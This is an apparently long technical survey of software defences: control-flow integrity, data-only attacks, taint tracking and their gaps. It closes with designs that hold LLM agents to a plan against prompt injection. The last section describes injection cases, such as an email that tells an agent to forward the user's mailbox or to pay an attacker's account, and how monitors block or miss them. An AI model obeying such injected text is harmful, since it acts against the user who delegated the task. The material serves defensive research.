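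The defenders' better response was to tighten the policy, starting with returns. All three groups' attacks relied on returning to places that had made no matching call, which a shadow stack forbids. Göktaş and colleagues recommended adding one, though they warned that calls and returns do not always match, because compilers sometimes let one function return on behalf of another. The slowdown was also an obstacle. Burow and colleagues cite averages of 3% to 14% for shadow stacks in software, but about 2% for experimental hardware that protects calls as well as returns.

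Industry tightened some rules and left others loose. Intel's processor design, announced in 2016, has a precise shadow stack for returns but a single label for all computed calls and jumps. Microsoft added CFGuard to its compiler to protect calls and jumps. Burow and colleagues judged it roughly as precise as bin-CFI and found that it slowed their test programs by only 2.3%.

Compilers can do better than this because the source code records what kind of arguments each function takes. They can stop a call that passes one number from reaching a function that expects two pieces of text. But *Efficient Forward-Edge Control-Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries via Arm BTI* (Yue, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many schemes for software without source code still suffer from imprecise analysis and noticeable slowdowns.

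Burow and colleagues compared the newer schemes by their equivalence classes, the groups of destinations that a scheme treats as interchangeable. Their score is the number of classes divided by the size of the largest. A scheme that puts all 1,000 of a program's possible destinations in one class scores 0.001. A scheme that makes 100 classes, the largest with 50 members, scores 2. Unlike AIR, this score falls when a scheme leaves one very large class among many small ones.

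They applied five schemes to a standard set of test programs:

| Scheme | How it groups the destinations of computed calls | What the comparison found |
|---|---|---|
| Lockdown | One class per library; works without source code | The largest classes, up to ten times the size of those from compilers; has a shadow stack |
| IFCC | Four settings, from a single class to exact function types | On one chess program, all four settings produced a single class |
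| LLVM-CFI 3.9 | By function type | More precise than IFCC, less precise than MCFI |
| MCFI | By function type | At least as many classes as IFCC on every program |
| πCFI | As MCFI, but enables destinations only as the program runs | 21.6% fewer classes available to an attacker than with MCFI |

Finer analysis clearly restricted the typical transfer more tightly. MCFI's median class was smaller than IFCC's on every program that ran with both. But its largest classes were at least as big as IFCC's, so Burow and colleagues concluded only that MCFI was at least as secure. An attacker has no reason to use the typical transfer when a much less restricted one is available. Burow and colleagues thought LLVM-CFI 3.9 might be more secure in practice because it had fewer very large classes, even though its classes were larger on average.

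Better analysis can shrink these large classes only so far. Burow and colleagues also recorded where each computed call went while the test programs ran normally. In six of them, including a compiler and the Perl interpreter, some calls went to an unusually large number of different functions. The programs needed all of those destinations for ordinary work, so no policy that fixes the permitted destinations in advance could remove them without breaking something.

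## What could attackers still do under a perfect policy?

Even if a program's control-flow graph allowed only the transfers the program needs, CFI would still check only where the program goes next, not the data it uses. An attacker who can change that data can often do as much harm as one who hijacks the program's control flow.

### Attacks that leave code addresses alone

Researchers had known since the 1980s that an attacker could corrupt ordinary data without changing any code address, but they generally thought such attacks were rare against real software. In 2005, the year CFI appeared, Chen, Xu and colleagues showed in *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* that many common programs were vulnerable to these attacks. They wrote new exploits for known bugs in five server programs. The public exploits for those bugs hijacked control flow, while the new ones corrupted only ordinary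 data.

| Program | What the attack corrupted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WU-FTPD, a file server | The stored identity of the logged-in user | The server kept running with an administrator's privileges |
| Null HTTPD, a web server | The setting that says which folder holds the programs visitors may run | A visitor could run any command |
| NetKit Telnetd, a remote-login server | The name of the program that checks passwords | The server started a command shell instead |
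| GHTTPD, a web server | The location of the visitor's request, after the server had checked the request | The server acted on a request it had never checked |
| An SSH server, for encrypted remote login | The yes-or-no value that records whether the user has logged in | The attacker got in without a password |

Each attack gained the same privileges as a hijack through the same bug. The SSH result is slightly weaker because the researchers turned off one of the server's checksum tests instead of computing the correct checksum for their message. A public exploit for the same bug had already solved that problem.

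CFI doesn't stop the SSH attack because the attack changes only the yes-or-no value that the server's login code checks. The code repeats a loop until that value becomes "yes", and then opens a session. Staying in the loop and leaving it are both normal, and the instruction that chooses between them contains both destinations, so CFI has no computed transfer to check.

These attacks were harder to write than hijacks. Chen and colleagues had to study how each program worked, and they failed to attack the mail server Sendmail because they didn't know it well enough. Much of the useful data was also out of reach when the bug occurred, because the program had not yet set it or had already finished with it. This suggests that keeping such data in memory as briefly as possible would be an easy precaution. The SSH attack would have failed if the server had reset the value to "no" after reading each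 message. Even so, the researchers expected attackers to learn to write these attacks once defences blocked hijacks.

### The strictest static policy

In 2015, Carlini and colleagues tested how much attackers could still do if the control-flow graph were as exact as possible. They imagined a policy called fully precise static CFI, which allows a transfer from one instruction to another if, and only if, some legitimate run of the program makes that transfer. Removing any of these transfers from the graph would break the program. Nobody knows how to build such a policy, but an attack that gets past it would also get past any real policy that checks each transfer by itself.

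They distinguish three classes of attack. In a data-only attack, the program executes a sequence of instructions that could also occur in a legitimate run. In the attack on Null HTTPD, for example, the server puts together the name of a program and starts it, as it would for any visitor, and only the name is wrong. Even a monitor that recorded every instruction and compared the record with all legitimate runs would find a match.

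A non-control-data attack also doesn't corrupt any code pointers, but it may make the program execute a sequence of instructions that never occurs in a legitimate run. In the SSH attack, the server rejects the password but still opens a session. A monitor that recorded the rejection could catch this, but CFI doesn't record it.

Control-flow bending is the broadest class and includes the other two. It also allows the attacker to corrupt code pointers, as long as every transfer stays within the permitted graph.

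Bending works because a static policy checks each transfer without considering earlier ones. Just as `sort` could return to the wrong place in `sort2`, any function with several callers can return to the wrong one. If one caller displays an account and another closes one, an attacker can start with a request to view an account and make the function return to the code that closes it. The policy permits each step because some legitimate run takes it, even though no legitimate run takes the steps in that order.

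The problem grows with the number of callers. Programs call their memory-allocation function from so many places that the list of permitted returns is very long. An attacker can also make a function return to an earlier call, so that the program repeats code its author meant to run once. Carlini and colleagues found many standard library functions that an attacker could use to redirect returns this way, so the original bug does not have to be in a frequently called function.

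A shadow stack prevents all of this for returns, but it does nothing for calls through function pointers or for ordinary yes-or-no branches.

### Six programs under the strictest policy

Carlini and colleagues then looked for attacks on six real programs. They let the attacker change memory at only one moment during the run, far less than the original CFI paper allowed. Since they could not build the policy, they checked by hand that each transfer in their attacks also occurred in normal use.

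| Program | Did the known bug give control over memory? | Arbitrary code with CFI alone | Arbitrary code with CFI and a shadow stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| nginx, a web server | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apache, a web server | No | Yes | Yes |
| smbclient, for shared files | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wireshark, a network analyser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Xpdf, a document viewer | Not established | Yes | No |
| MySQL client, for databases | Not established | Yes | No |

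The last two columns assume the attacker already controls memory. "Arbitrary code" means the attacker can use all of the program's permissions, whether by adding new code or reusing existing code. A "no" means the researchers found no way to do it.

The researchers concluded that powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six programs. The exception was Apache, where the known exploit depended on a corrupted function pointer and CFI stopped it before the attacker gained control of memory. The evidence for two of the five, Xpdf and MySQL, is incomplete because the researchers could not reproduce the public exploits and had to assume that an attacker could gain control of memory.

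The shadow stack prevented arbitrary code execution in three programs, including nginx. In nginx, only the main process starts other programs. Without a shadow stack, an attacker could reach the code that does this from the processes that handle visitors' requests, through a series of misdirected returns. With a shadow stack, no permitted path led from those processes to that code, so the attacker could still read the server's files and memory but could not start a program.

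CFI gave smbclient almost no protection. The program exists to carry out a user's commands on a file server, so an attacker who controls its memory can give any command the user could. Wireshark can save files, so an attacker who changes the file name can overwrite any file the user is allowed to write. Even a perfect control-flow graph therefore protects a program only to the extent that the program's legitimate abilities are harmless when an attacker uses them.

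Carlini and colleagues concluded that fully precise static CFI is neither completely broken nor totally secure. With a shadow stack, it at least forces attackers to tailor each attack to a particular program.

### How much can corrupted data compute?

Most known attacks on ordinary data changed only a value or two, so a defender could still have argued that such attacks are limited. Carlini and colleagues had found an exception, a standard text-formatting function that can perform any computation if an attacker controls its inputs. But library makers can restrict a single function, and some already had.

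*Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) showed that attackers don't need any special function. Programs constantly add numbers, copy values and follow pointers. An attacker who controls which values these operations use can treat each operation as an instruction, and can chain the instructions together with a loop that they can keep running. As in ROP, the attacker builds a new computation from pieces of the program's own code, but every piece must lie on a path the program could legitimately take.

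The researchers searched nine programs with known bugs. Eight contained all the kinds of operation needed for arbitrary computation. In two of these, the file server ProFTPD and Wireshark, the researchers confirmed that an attacker could join the operations by exploiting the actual bug. They confirmed only two partly because people had to connect the operations that a tool had found.

Hu and colleagues also built three complete attacks. One obtained a server's private encryption key, which was stored at a random place in memory, by following a chain of pointers inside the server. No address had to leak over the network. Another attack interacted with its target more than 700 times, and the third changed memory permissions to get past a particular CFI implementation.

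The result concerns only what an attacker can compute. An attacker who can perform any calculation in a program's memory does not thereby gain a way to delete files if the program never deletes them. *Practical Data-Only Attack Generation* (Johannesmeyer et al., 2024) adds that real attackers rarely need arbitrary computation. They want to run a command or write to a file, and many programs do both in normal operation.

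### Attacks on the data behind the checks

So far the checks themselves have worked perfectly. But a check also needs data, such as the list of permitted destinations, and Conti, Crane and colleagues attacked that data in *Losing Control* (2015). They studied the CFI protections that Google had contributed to the LLVM and GCC compilers, and tested their attacks on the Chromium browser after putting an old bug back into it.

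LLVM's check compared each destination with a table of permitted ones, and the program kept the table's location in a register. Compilers routinely save registers to the stack while another function runs, then restore them. An attacker who altered the saved copy could make the check use the wrong table and allow a forbidden call. Abadi and colleagues had assumed in their proof that attackers could not change the registers used by the checks, but an ordinary compiler optimisation had made that assumption false.

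In the 64-bit version of Chromium, about 120,000 of 460,000 checks appeared to have this weakness. Conti and colleagues did not confirm each one, but their attack needed only one weak check. They fixed the LLVM scheme by making the program recalculate the location before each check, which slowed their test programs by a further 0.46% on average.

Researchers also found a gap in 32-bit Windows. When a program asks the operating system for a service, the system must know where to resume the program afterwards, and Windows kept that address in memory the program could change. CFI covered the program's own control transfers but not the return from the operating system, so even an exact control-flow graph and a secure shadow stack would not have stopped an attacker who overwrote the address.

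Shadow stacks have a similar weakness if they depend on secrecy. The 2005 design used a processor feature to keep the shadow stack out of reach, but 64-bit x86 processors largely dropped that feature. Some later designs hid the stack at an unknown address, which an attacker who can read memory may be able to find. Stronger isolation slows programs more, and one system that kept its shadow stack out of the program's reach slowed programs by 19% on average.

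Better engineering can fix faults of this kind, as the LLVM repair shows, but it cannot stop a data-only attack, in which every check works as intended.

### From handcraft to automation

Chen and colleagues had expected these attacks to become easier with experience, and researchers have since automated much of the work. *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses* (Chong, 2025) traces the progress. (Chong counts control-flow bending as a non-control-data attack, whereas Carlini and colleagues define it more broadly.) In 2015, *Automatic Generation of Data-Oriented Exploits* (Hu, Chua and colleagues) presented a method for finding ways to join separate flows of data in a program. By 2018, another tool could assemble an attack from the program's own blocks of code, given a description of what the attacker wanted. The user still had to specify where in the program to start, and the program had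 to have a bug that let the attacker write to memory.

Johannesmeyer and colleagues took a simpler approach with their tool, Einstein. It marks all the data that an attacker could change, runs the program on ordinary requests, and follows the marks to see which data reaches sensitive calls to the operating system. It then tries changing that data. The researchers assumed that CFI and a shadow stack were in place, and that the attacker already had a bug that let them write anywhere in memory.

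*Data-Only Attacks Are Easier than You Think* (2024) reports the results of running a tool called Einstein on five popular servers. The tool found between 92 and 2,105 sensitive requests per server that used data an attacker could change. In four of the five servers, at least 82% of these requests used some of that data unchanged from memory, so an attacker would not need to work out how the program transforms it. For nginx, Einstein produced 944 working exploits, one of which ran a program of the attacker's choice. The true numbers are probably higher, because the servers' test suites exercised less than half of each server's code.

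Chen and colleagues were therefore right that the effort would fall. It is less clear whether attackers have switched in large numbers, since Johannesmeyer and colleagues say the earlier tools have seen minimal practical use.

### Checking the data as well

The most direct defense is to apply the idea of CFI to data. *Securing Software by Enforcing Data-Flow Integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006) observes that almost all attacks on programs written in unsafe languages disturb the intended flow of data, whether or not they hijack control. Data-flow integrity for programs (DFI) starts with an analysis that lists, for each instruction that reads a value, the instructions that may have written it. As the program runs, a protected table records which instruction last wrote to each memory location. Before each read, the program checks that the last instruction to write to that location is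 on the list.

This would catch the SSH attack. Only the login code should ever set the yes-or-no value, and in the attack a different part of the server overwrote it. The trouble is that programs read and write memory far more often than they make computed jumps. Chong gives the following slowdowns, which come from separate experiments and are only roughly comparable:

| Defence | What it enforces | Average slowdown |
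|---|---|---|
| SoftBound with CETS | Full memory safety: every access stays within an object that still exists | 116% |
| DFI | Every value read comes from a permitted instruction | 43% to 104% |
| TMDFI | A form of DFI with hardware support and 256 labels | 39% |
| KPDFI | DFI for selected kinds of data only | 9.5% |
| WIT | Every write stays within a permitted group of objects, with at most 256 groups | 7% |
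| HDFI | Sensitive data carries a one-bit mark; needs new hardware | Under 2% |

The faster schemes save time by protecting less data or drawing coarser distinctions. With only 256 groups, a large program must put many unrelated objects in the same group, and an attacker can then misuse one object in place of another. Merged labels caused the same problem in CFI. Chong finds that slowdowns, incompatibility with existing software or hardware, and narrow coverage have kept defences of this kind out of commercial use.

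Johannesmeyer and colleagues explain why data is much harder to protect than control flow. An attacker who hijacks control flow usually has to corrupt a code pointer and misdirect a computed transfer, so a defender has a fairly small set of things to guard. A data-only attack may corrupt any value and affect any operation. They conclude that current defences can be comprehensive or practical, but generally not both.

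Even full DFI would not have stopped the Nimda worm, which made web servers start the wrong program without corrupting their memory. Each value came from an instruction that was supposed to write it, so DFI would have found no violation. To block the attack, a defence would have needed to track the visitor's text from the request to the point where the server selected a program to start.

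## Where did taint tracking lose track of untrusted data?

Taint tracking marks untrusted data when it enters a program and passes the mark on whenever the program copies the data or computes with it. Some agent designs label data in a similar way. A check for taint marks could, in principle, have stopped the Nimda worm. But marks can go missing, and most attempts to prevent this have ended up marking too much data.

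### Marks, rules and checks

In 2005, Newsome and Song, in *Dynamic Taint Analysis for Automatic Detection, Analysis, and Signature Generation of Exploits*, presented TaintCheck, a tool that tracks untrusted data through finished programs without needing their source code. By default it works as follows:

1. **Source.** TaintCheck marks every byte that arrives from the network. It stores the marks in a separate area, with an entry for each byte of the program's memory.
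2. **Propagation.** When an instruction moves data or does arithmetic, TaintCheck marks the result if any of the inputs had a mark. Constants written into the program have none.
3. **Sink.** A sink is a place where untrusted data could do harm. TaintCheck watches jump addresses and format strings, which tell a C printing function how to lay out its output and which attackers can use to read or change memory.
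4. **Check.** Just before the program uses a value at a sink, TaintCheck looks for a mark and raises an alarm if it finds one.

*All You Ever Wanted to Know About Dynamic Taint Analysis* (Schwartz, Avgerinos and Brumley, 2010) defined the method formally and called such a set of rules a taint policy. In one of its examples, a program reads a number, doubles it, adds 5 and jumps to the resulting address. If the visitor sends 20, the result is 45. The tracker stops the program before it jumps there, because the result is still marked as untrusted after the multiplication and addition.

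CFI checks where a jump leads, whereas taint tracking checks where the jump's target address came from. Taint tracking therefore needs no control-flow graph, and it can stop a jump that a coarse-grained CFI policy would allow. But the check may come late, because an attacker's return address sits in memory unchecked until the function returns. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the function may change files or send data in the meantime.

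In early tests, TaintCheck detected every attack that Newsome and Song tried, including existing exploits for three real servers. It raised no false alarms on 15 ordinary programs, including a name server that handled 158,855 recorded requests from Princeton University. The main drawback was that programs ran between 1.5 and 40 times slower. One compression job took 305 seconds instead of 8.2. The researchers had not yet optimised the tool, and they suggested that checking only a fraction of a server's requests could still reveal a new worm early.

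The default policy would not have stopped Nimda, because it did not check which program a server was about to start. Newsome and Song built that check but left it off by default because it would have raised alarms on ordinary requests to the Apache web server, which uses part of the web address to choose a program.

### The same information without the mark

Suppose a visitor sends either 0 or 1 to the following program, where := means "set to". The table shows what happens if the visitor sends 1.

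| Line | Statement | Value after the line | Does the value have a mark? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `x := input` | x is 1 | Yes |
| 2 | `y := x` | y is 1 | Yes |
| 3 | `z := 0` | z is 0 | No |
| 4 | `if x = 1 then z := 1` | z is 1 | No |

If the visitor sends 0, line 4 does nothing and z stays at 0. In both cases y and z end up equal to x, but only y is marked. This is because line 4 sets z to a constant from the program's own code, and constants are trusted.

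Line 2 is an explicit flow, in which information passes through copying or arithmetic. Line 4 is an implicit flow, in which it passes through a decision. This decision carries only one bit, but Cavallaro, Saxena and Sekar point out in *On the Limits of Information Flow Techniques for Malware Analysis and Containment* (2008) that a program can repeat it in a loop to transfer any amount of information.

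Newsome and Song described this gap and deliberately left it open. They considered raising an alarm whenever marked data influenced a branch, which might have caught attacks on values such as the SSH server's record of whether a user has logged in. But untrusted data routinely influences branches, because a server has to respond to requests, and they saw no reliable way to tell the normal cases from attacks.

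Schwartz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. In undertainting, the tracker misses a flow from a source to a sink, so an attack may go unnoticed. In overtainting, it marks a value that did not come from an untrusted source, which leads to false alarms.

Undertainting can begin at the source. TaintCheck trusted files by default, but a news server called innd wrote network data to disk and then read it back, so that data would no longer have been marked as untrusted. When Newsome and Song also marked data from most files as untrusted, two programs raised false alarms because of their own configuration files. Trusting those particular files easily fixed the problem, but gaps in the propagation rules have been much harder to close.

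### Following addresses

Programs often use one value to look up another in a table. IIS, the Microsoft web server that Nimda attacked, converted incoming characters to a different encoding this way. Newsome and Song note that the converted text was not marked as untrusted, because the server copied it from its own table and used the incoming characters only to choose which entries to copy.

The gap is more dangerous if the table contains jump addresses, because an attacker can then choose where the program goes next without supplying the address. A tracker can close the gap by marking anything the program looks up using a marked value, a rule known as pointer tainting. However, Schwartz and colleagues found that tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, legitimately uses the first byte of each packet to look up the function that prints the packet. Under pointer tainting, almost every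 run of tcpdump would raise an alarm.

Researchers still wanted pointer tainting to work because it was one of the few ways to detect non-control-data attacks without a program's source code. They also used it to look for malware that records what people type. Slowinska and Bos examined both uses in 2009 and concluded that nearly every version was flawed. They judged the method fundamentally unsuitable for detecting such malware automatically. They thought it might have some value against memory corruption on certain systems, though not on x86 processors, and that it would still miss some attacks. Most of the improvements they considered were impractical or made the method worse at detecting attacks.

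A rebuttal, *Tainting is not pointless* (2010), argued that many of these criticisms applied only to malware analysis, and that pointer tainting remained promising against memory corruption. In *Pointer Tainting Still Pointless*, Slowinska and Bos (2010) stood by their view of pointer tainting but conceded in the subtitle that "we all see the point of tainting". The dispute was therefore mainly about pointer tainting as a defence against memory corruption, and neither side rejected basic taint tracking.

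### Following decisions

A tracker can also follow decisions. When an "if" condition depends on marked data, the tracker marks everything the program writes until the branches rejoin. In the four-line program, z now gets a mark if the visitor sends 1.

But z still gets no mark if the visitor sends 0. The program skips the assignment to z, so no instruction runs that could pass the mark on, even though z is 0 only because x was 0. To mark z correctly, the tracker would have to account for what the program would have written on the branch it did not take. Cavallaro and colleagues reserve "implicit flow" for this harder case and call the ordinary case "control dependence".

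Schwartz and colleagues explain that a tracker cannot work out control dependence from a single run. If a program sets one value inside a branch and another after it, the run alone does not show which value depended on the branch condition. Finding out also requires analysing the code, and for machine code that analysis often cannot determine which parts of memory an untaken branch would have changed.

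Even a tracker that correctly follows untrusted data through a program's decisions will raise alarms about ordinary programs. Cavallaro and colleagues give the example of a program that downloads stock prices or weather data. It reads one byte from the network to tell whether it is receiving text or an image, then saves the data in `data.txt` or `data.jpg`. The program's author chose both names, but the tracker marks the file name as untrusted because the byte from the network determined which one was used. A program that checks its input before opening a file has the same problem, because the safety check makes the file name look as if it came from the attacker.

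King, Hicks and colleagues (2008), in *Implicit Flows*, measured this trade-off on code for logging in and for encryption. Their tool analysed programs in advance instead of watching them run, and it looked for secrets that could reach a public output. This is the same problem in reverse, with secrets leaking out instead of untrusted data getting in. The results in *Implicit Flows* can be divided by type of flow:

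| Type of flow | Alarms | Real leaks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 17 | 17 | 0 |
| Implicit | 870 | 145 | 725 |

A tool that followed only explicit flows would have raised no false alarms, but it would have missed 145 of the 162 leaks. Following implicit flows revealed those leaks but produced five false alarms for each one. Most of the false alarms came from operations that might fail, for example because a pointer was empty. The tool treated each possible failure as a decision that could reveal a secret. The share of implicit leaks is probably lower in other software than in login code, which exists to make a decision based on a secret.

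Most practical tools have left this gap open. King and colleagues note that the tools that had found security problems in real software, such as the taint modes of Perl and Ruby, concentrated on explicit flows.

Marks also build up as a program runs, because the basic rules add them and never remove them. For example, a common x86 instruction combines a value with itself and always gives zero. The basic rules would mark the result even though an attacker cannot affect it. TaintCheck treats this instruction as a special case, but it does not recognise longer calculations that always give the same answer. As more data is marked, a mark becomes a weaker sign that an attacker has any real control over it.

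### What it would mean to lose nothing

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer defined an exact standard, called noninterference, for people sharing a computer. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Let *w* be any sequence of commands given by all the users, and let *w* − *G* be the same sequence with the commands of group *G* deleted. Group *G* does not interfere with user *u* if, for every possible *w*,

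output to *u* after *w* = output to *u* after (*w* − *G*).

For untrusted data, *G* is the attacker and the output is anything that matters for security. The definition applies however information travels, including through copying, table lookups and decisions. The four-line program fails the test for z because changing the visitor's input changes z. Noninterference is a comparison between runs, so watching a program run once is not enough to establish it.

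Goguen and Meseguer criticized methods that start by listing every possible flow of information. Such methods join the flows into chains, and somebody has to examine even the many chains that can never occur in practice. Goguen and Meseguer preferred to first state which users must not affect which others, and then prove that the system satisfies those restrictions.

Very few useful programs satisfy noninterference completely. A login page has to reveal whether a password was right, and a web server has to let visitors choose a page. Developers therefore allow exceptions, such as declassification, the deliberate release of some information about a secret. The equivalent for untrusted data is endorsement, in which the developer declares a value safe, usually after a check, and the tracker removes its mark. For instance, a program may check that a number is within a table's bounds before using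 it to look up an entry.

If the developer's check overlooks a case, the tracker removes the taint mark from a value that the attacker still controls, and no sink will raise an alarm. Newsome and Song recommend removing the mark from the checked value but leaving the alarm at the sink on. If an attacker then overwrites the value after the check, the new data will be marked and can still trigger the alarm.

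### Who wrote the code?

These gaps matter less when the program is benign and only its data is malicious. Cavallaro and colleagues consider taint tracking quite robust in this setting. The attacker cannot add an "if" statement or a table to the program, and has to find an existing one that passes enough information to a sink. The developer can also add endorsements where benign code causes false alarms. A plan-constrained agent resembles this setting in one respect, because the attacker does not write the plan.

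An attacker who wrote the code can create gaps in taint tracking at will. The code can pass any value through conditional branches instead of copying it, and Cavallaro and colleagues found this easy enough to automate. A defender also can't rely on endorsements in a program the attacker wrote.

Hostile code that runs inside a legitimate program, such as a malicious browser extension, can leak a secret without reading it. The extension changes ordinary values that the browser uses, so that the browser itself sends the secret to the wrong place. A tracker that checks whether the extension reads the secret therefore misses the leak. Cavallaro and colleagues demonstrated this problem in Lynx, a text-based browser.

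They also attacked the marks themselves. Many trackers update a value and its mark in two separate steps, and hostile code running at the same time can act between them. In a small test program on a four-core machine, the attacker's value was marked safe between 60% and 80% of the time when the program used it. Making the two updates inseparable would fix this, but in trackers built into the program it would slow down every write to memory. Like the weakness with saved registers in LLVM's version of CFI, this one comes from how the defence was built and does not depend on implicit flows.

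Taint tracking is harder when the whole program is hostile. Cavallaro and colleagues examined a published method for detecting bots, programs that carry out commands from a remote controller. The method raises an alarm when data from the network reaches a sensitive request to the operating system. A bot can evade it by using branches to reproduce its commands instead of copying them directly. If the tracker also follows branches, it starts to raise alarms about harmless programs such as a stock ticker. To catch the effects of branches not taken, it has to treat everything the program writes as untrusted. The defender might as well label the whole program untrusted and not track its data.

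## How is an agent held to a plan?

An attacker does not write a plan-constrained agent's plan, but may still try to make the agent depart from it.

Suppose a user tells an agent to "pay the invoice in the latest email from my supplier". An ordinary agent reads the email into its context and then chooses its next tool call. If the email tells the agent to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, the model may do that too. The runtime has no basis for blocking that call, because the model chooses every call from its context, including the payment the user wanted.

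### Planning before reading

A plan-constrained agent could turn the same request into three steps:

| Step | Call in the plan | Where untrusted text enters | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `email := read_latest(supplier)` | The result is untrusted | This is the first call in the plan, and the sender is the user's supplier |
| 2 | `invoice := extract(email)` | The whole email goes to a model that has no tools | The result consists of an account number and an amount |
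| 3 | `pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)` | Both arguments come from the email | This is the next call in the plan |

If the sentence in the email leads a model to request `forward_mailbox`, the monitor blocks the call because it isn't in the plan. The attacker can still change the account number in step 3, just as the malicious calendar entry could change the text of the email to the boss. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that planning first doesn't protect against malicious text in the user's own request, such as text copied from a web page.

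Designs differ in how tightly they hold the agent to its plan. A tool filter is a loose version: the model chooses at the start which tools it will need, and the runtime switches off the rest. In the invoice example, the payment tool stays on throughout, so an injected second payment would go through. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend giving the executor, the part of the agent that carries out the plan, only the tool for the current step. The email then can't trigger a payment during step 2. But they also allow the executor to be a small agent that works in a loop, which could still pay twice during step 3. A monitor that allows each planned call only once, in order, would block the second payment.

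Del Rosario and colleagues also describe agents that write a new plan when a step fails. Replanning makes the agents more reliable, but if the planner reads the failed step's output, an attacker can influence the new plan.

### A planner and a quarantined model

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the agent between two models. The planner, which he calls the privileged model, has tools and never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. With the invoice, they would work as follows:

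1. The planner asks for the supplier's latest email. The controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1`, and tells the planner only that `$VAR1` is ready.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to find the account number and amount in `$VAR1`. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The planner asks for a payment using `$VAR2`. The controller fills in the real values and makes the payment.

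Willison's planner may still choose its calls one at a time. The email cannot affect its choices because the planner works only with variable names. Willison allows one exception, for answers that software can verify. If the quarantined model must pick from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison assumes that the quarantined model could "go rogue at any moment", so the protection depends on the controller. One programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo it. The quarantined model can also write something misleading that the user acts on. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

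Google DeepMind's CaMeL develops this design further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it as an agent that writes a complete program for the task before it handles untrusted data. The program can call tools and can pass text to models that have no tools. Girrens and Wang (2026) report in *SPA* that CaMeL also attaches a record to each value of where it came from and who may receive it. Each tool has its own policy about these records. A payment tool's policy could, for instance, require the account number to come from the user's own list of suppliers, which would stop an attacker from substituting another account. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's security therefore depends on someone writing a correct and complete policy for every tool.

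### Labels for trust and secrecy

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies taint tracking to the agent's whole conversation. Its system, FIDES, gives each piece of data two labels, one recording whether it is trusted and one listing who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. FIDES cannot determine which parts of the context a model used, so it gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the context.

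Before each tool call, FIDES can apply two checks:

- A call with serious consequences may proceed only if the choice of tool and the arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends data out may proceed only if everyone who will receive the data is allowed to read it.

These labels alone would make the invoice agent nearly useless, because once it had read the email, its whole context would be untrusted and the first check would block the payment. FIDES therefore also uses Willison's variables, but only for data that would change the context's label. The planner might receive the sender's address, which mail servers can authenticate, while the body of the email stays hidden in a variable. The planner can then choose the payment tool in a trusted context, even though the account number remains untrusted.

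A developer can set different requirements for different arguments. Costa and colleagues give the example of a messaging tool that needs a trusted recipient but accepts untrusted text in the message. By the same reasoning, a payment tool might accept an amount from the email but not an account number.

Some requests, such as "pay the invoice if there is one", require giving the planner some information from the email. FIDES can get a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model and show the planner only that answer. A developer may allow this because a one-bit answer is too short to contain an instruction, although the attacker may still control the answer.

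Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if no single sequence of calls would work for all possible data. Given the request "do what the supplier's email asks", for example, a planner can plan almost nothing before the agent reads the email. They classify 5% of the office tasks and 44% of the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, as data-dependent. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 papers and found that many defences and benchmarks largely overlook such tasks.

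The checks reduced the number of tasks the agent could complete. With GPT-4o, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without attacks. With labels and checks but no variables, it completed 37.5%, and FIDES raised this to 52.5%. Many of the remaining failures were by design, because the task told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. In the tests with attacks, 152 injections succeeded against the ordinary agent across AgentDojo's four settings. By the researchers' count, none succeeded against FIDES with its checks on.

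FIDES formally guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that if the sequence of tool calls stays the same, changing the secret data cannot change anything an attacker can observe. But the sequence itself may depend on secrets, so an attacker who sees which calls the agent makes may learn something. Costa and colleagues left this gap on purpose, because full noninterference would in effect forbid any publicly visible call after the agent had read something secret.

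### Rules for calls, arguments and groups of agents

A monitor can also restrict an agent without fixing the order of its steps. *Progent* (2025) uses rules that allow or forbid each tool call depending on its arguments. For the invoice, a rule might allow payments only to listed suppliers and up to a certain amount. A rule can also specify what happens instead when the monitor blocks a call.

People can write Progent's rules by hand, or a model can write them for each request. When a model writes them, it removes tools irrelevant to the request and lists restrictions on the arguments of the rest. After a tool call, a model can also decide whether the result justifies changing the rules. This helps with tasks whose later steps depend on what the agent finds, but the permissions are no longer fixed before the agent reads untrusted text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations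 of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies this update step as a possible vulnerability because the step relies on a carefully worded prompt. The paper recommends that a separate model, isolated from the main agent, judge each update. It also warns that people make mistakes when writing such rules by hand.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* describes a monitor that decides separately whether a call may happen and whether each sensitive argument is legitimate. Untrusted text can supply a sensitive argument only if trusted code has checked the value and approved it for that argument. In the invoice task, an approved amount could not be reused as an account number. Permission for the call works only once, so the email could not cause a second payment.

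This monitor checks who influenced the choice of each argument as well as where its text came from. Suppose the email persuades the model to pick another supplier on the user's own list. The account number would come from a trusted list, but the attacker would have chosen it, so the monitor would treat it as untrusted. This requires a reliable record of everything that might have influenced each argument. The monitor checks only whether a call is authorised, and an authorised call can still be a mistake.

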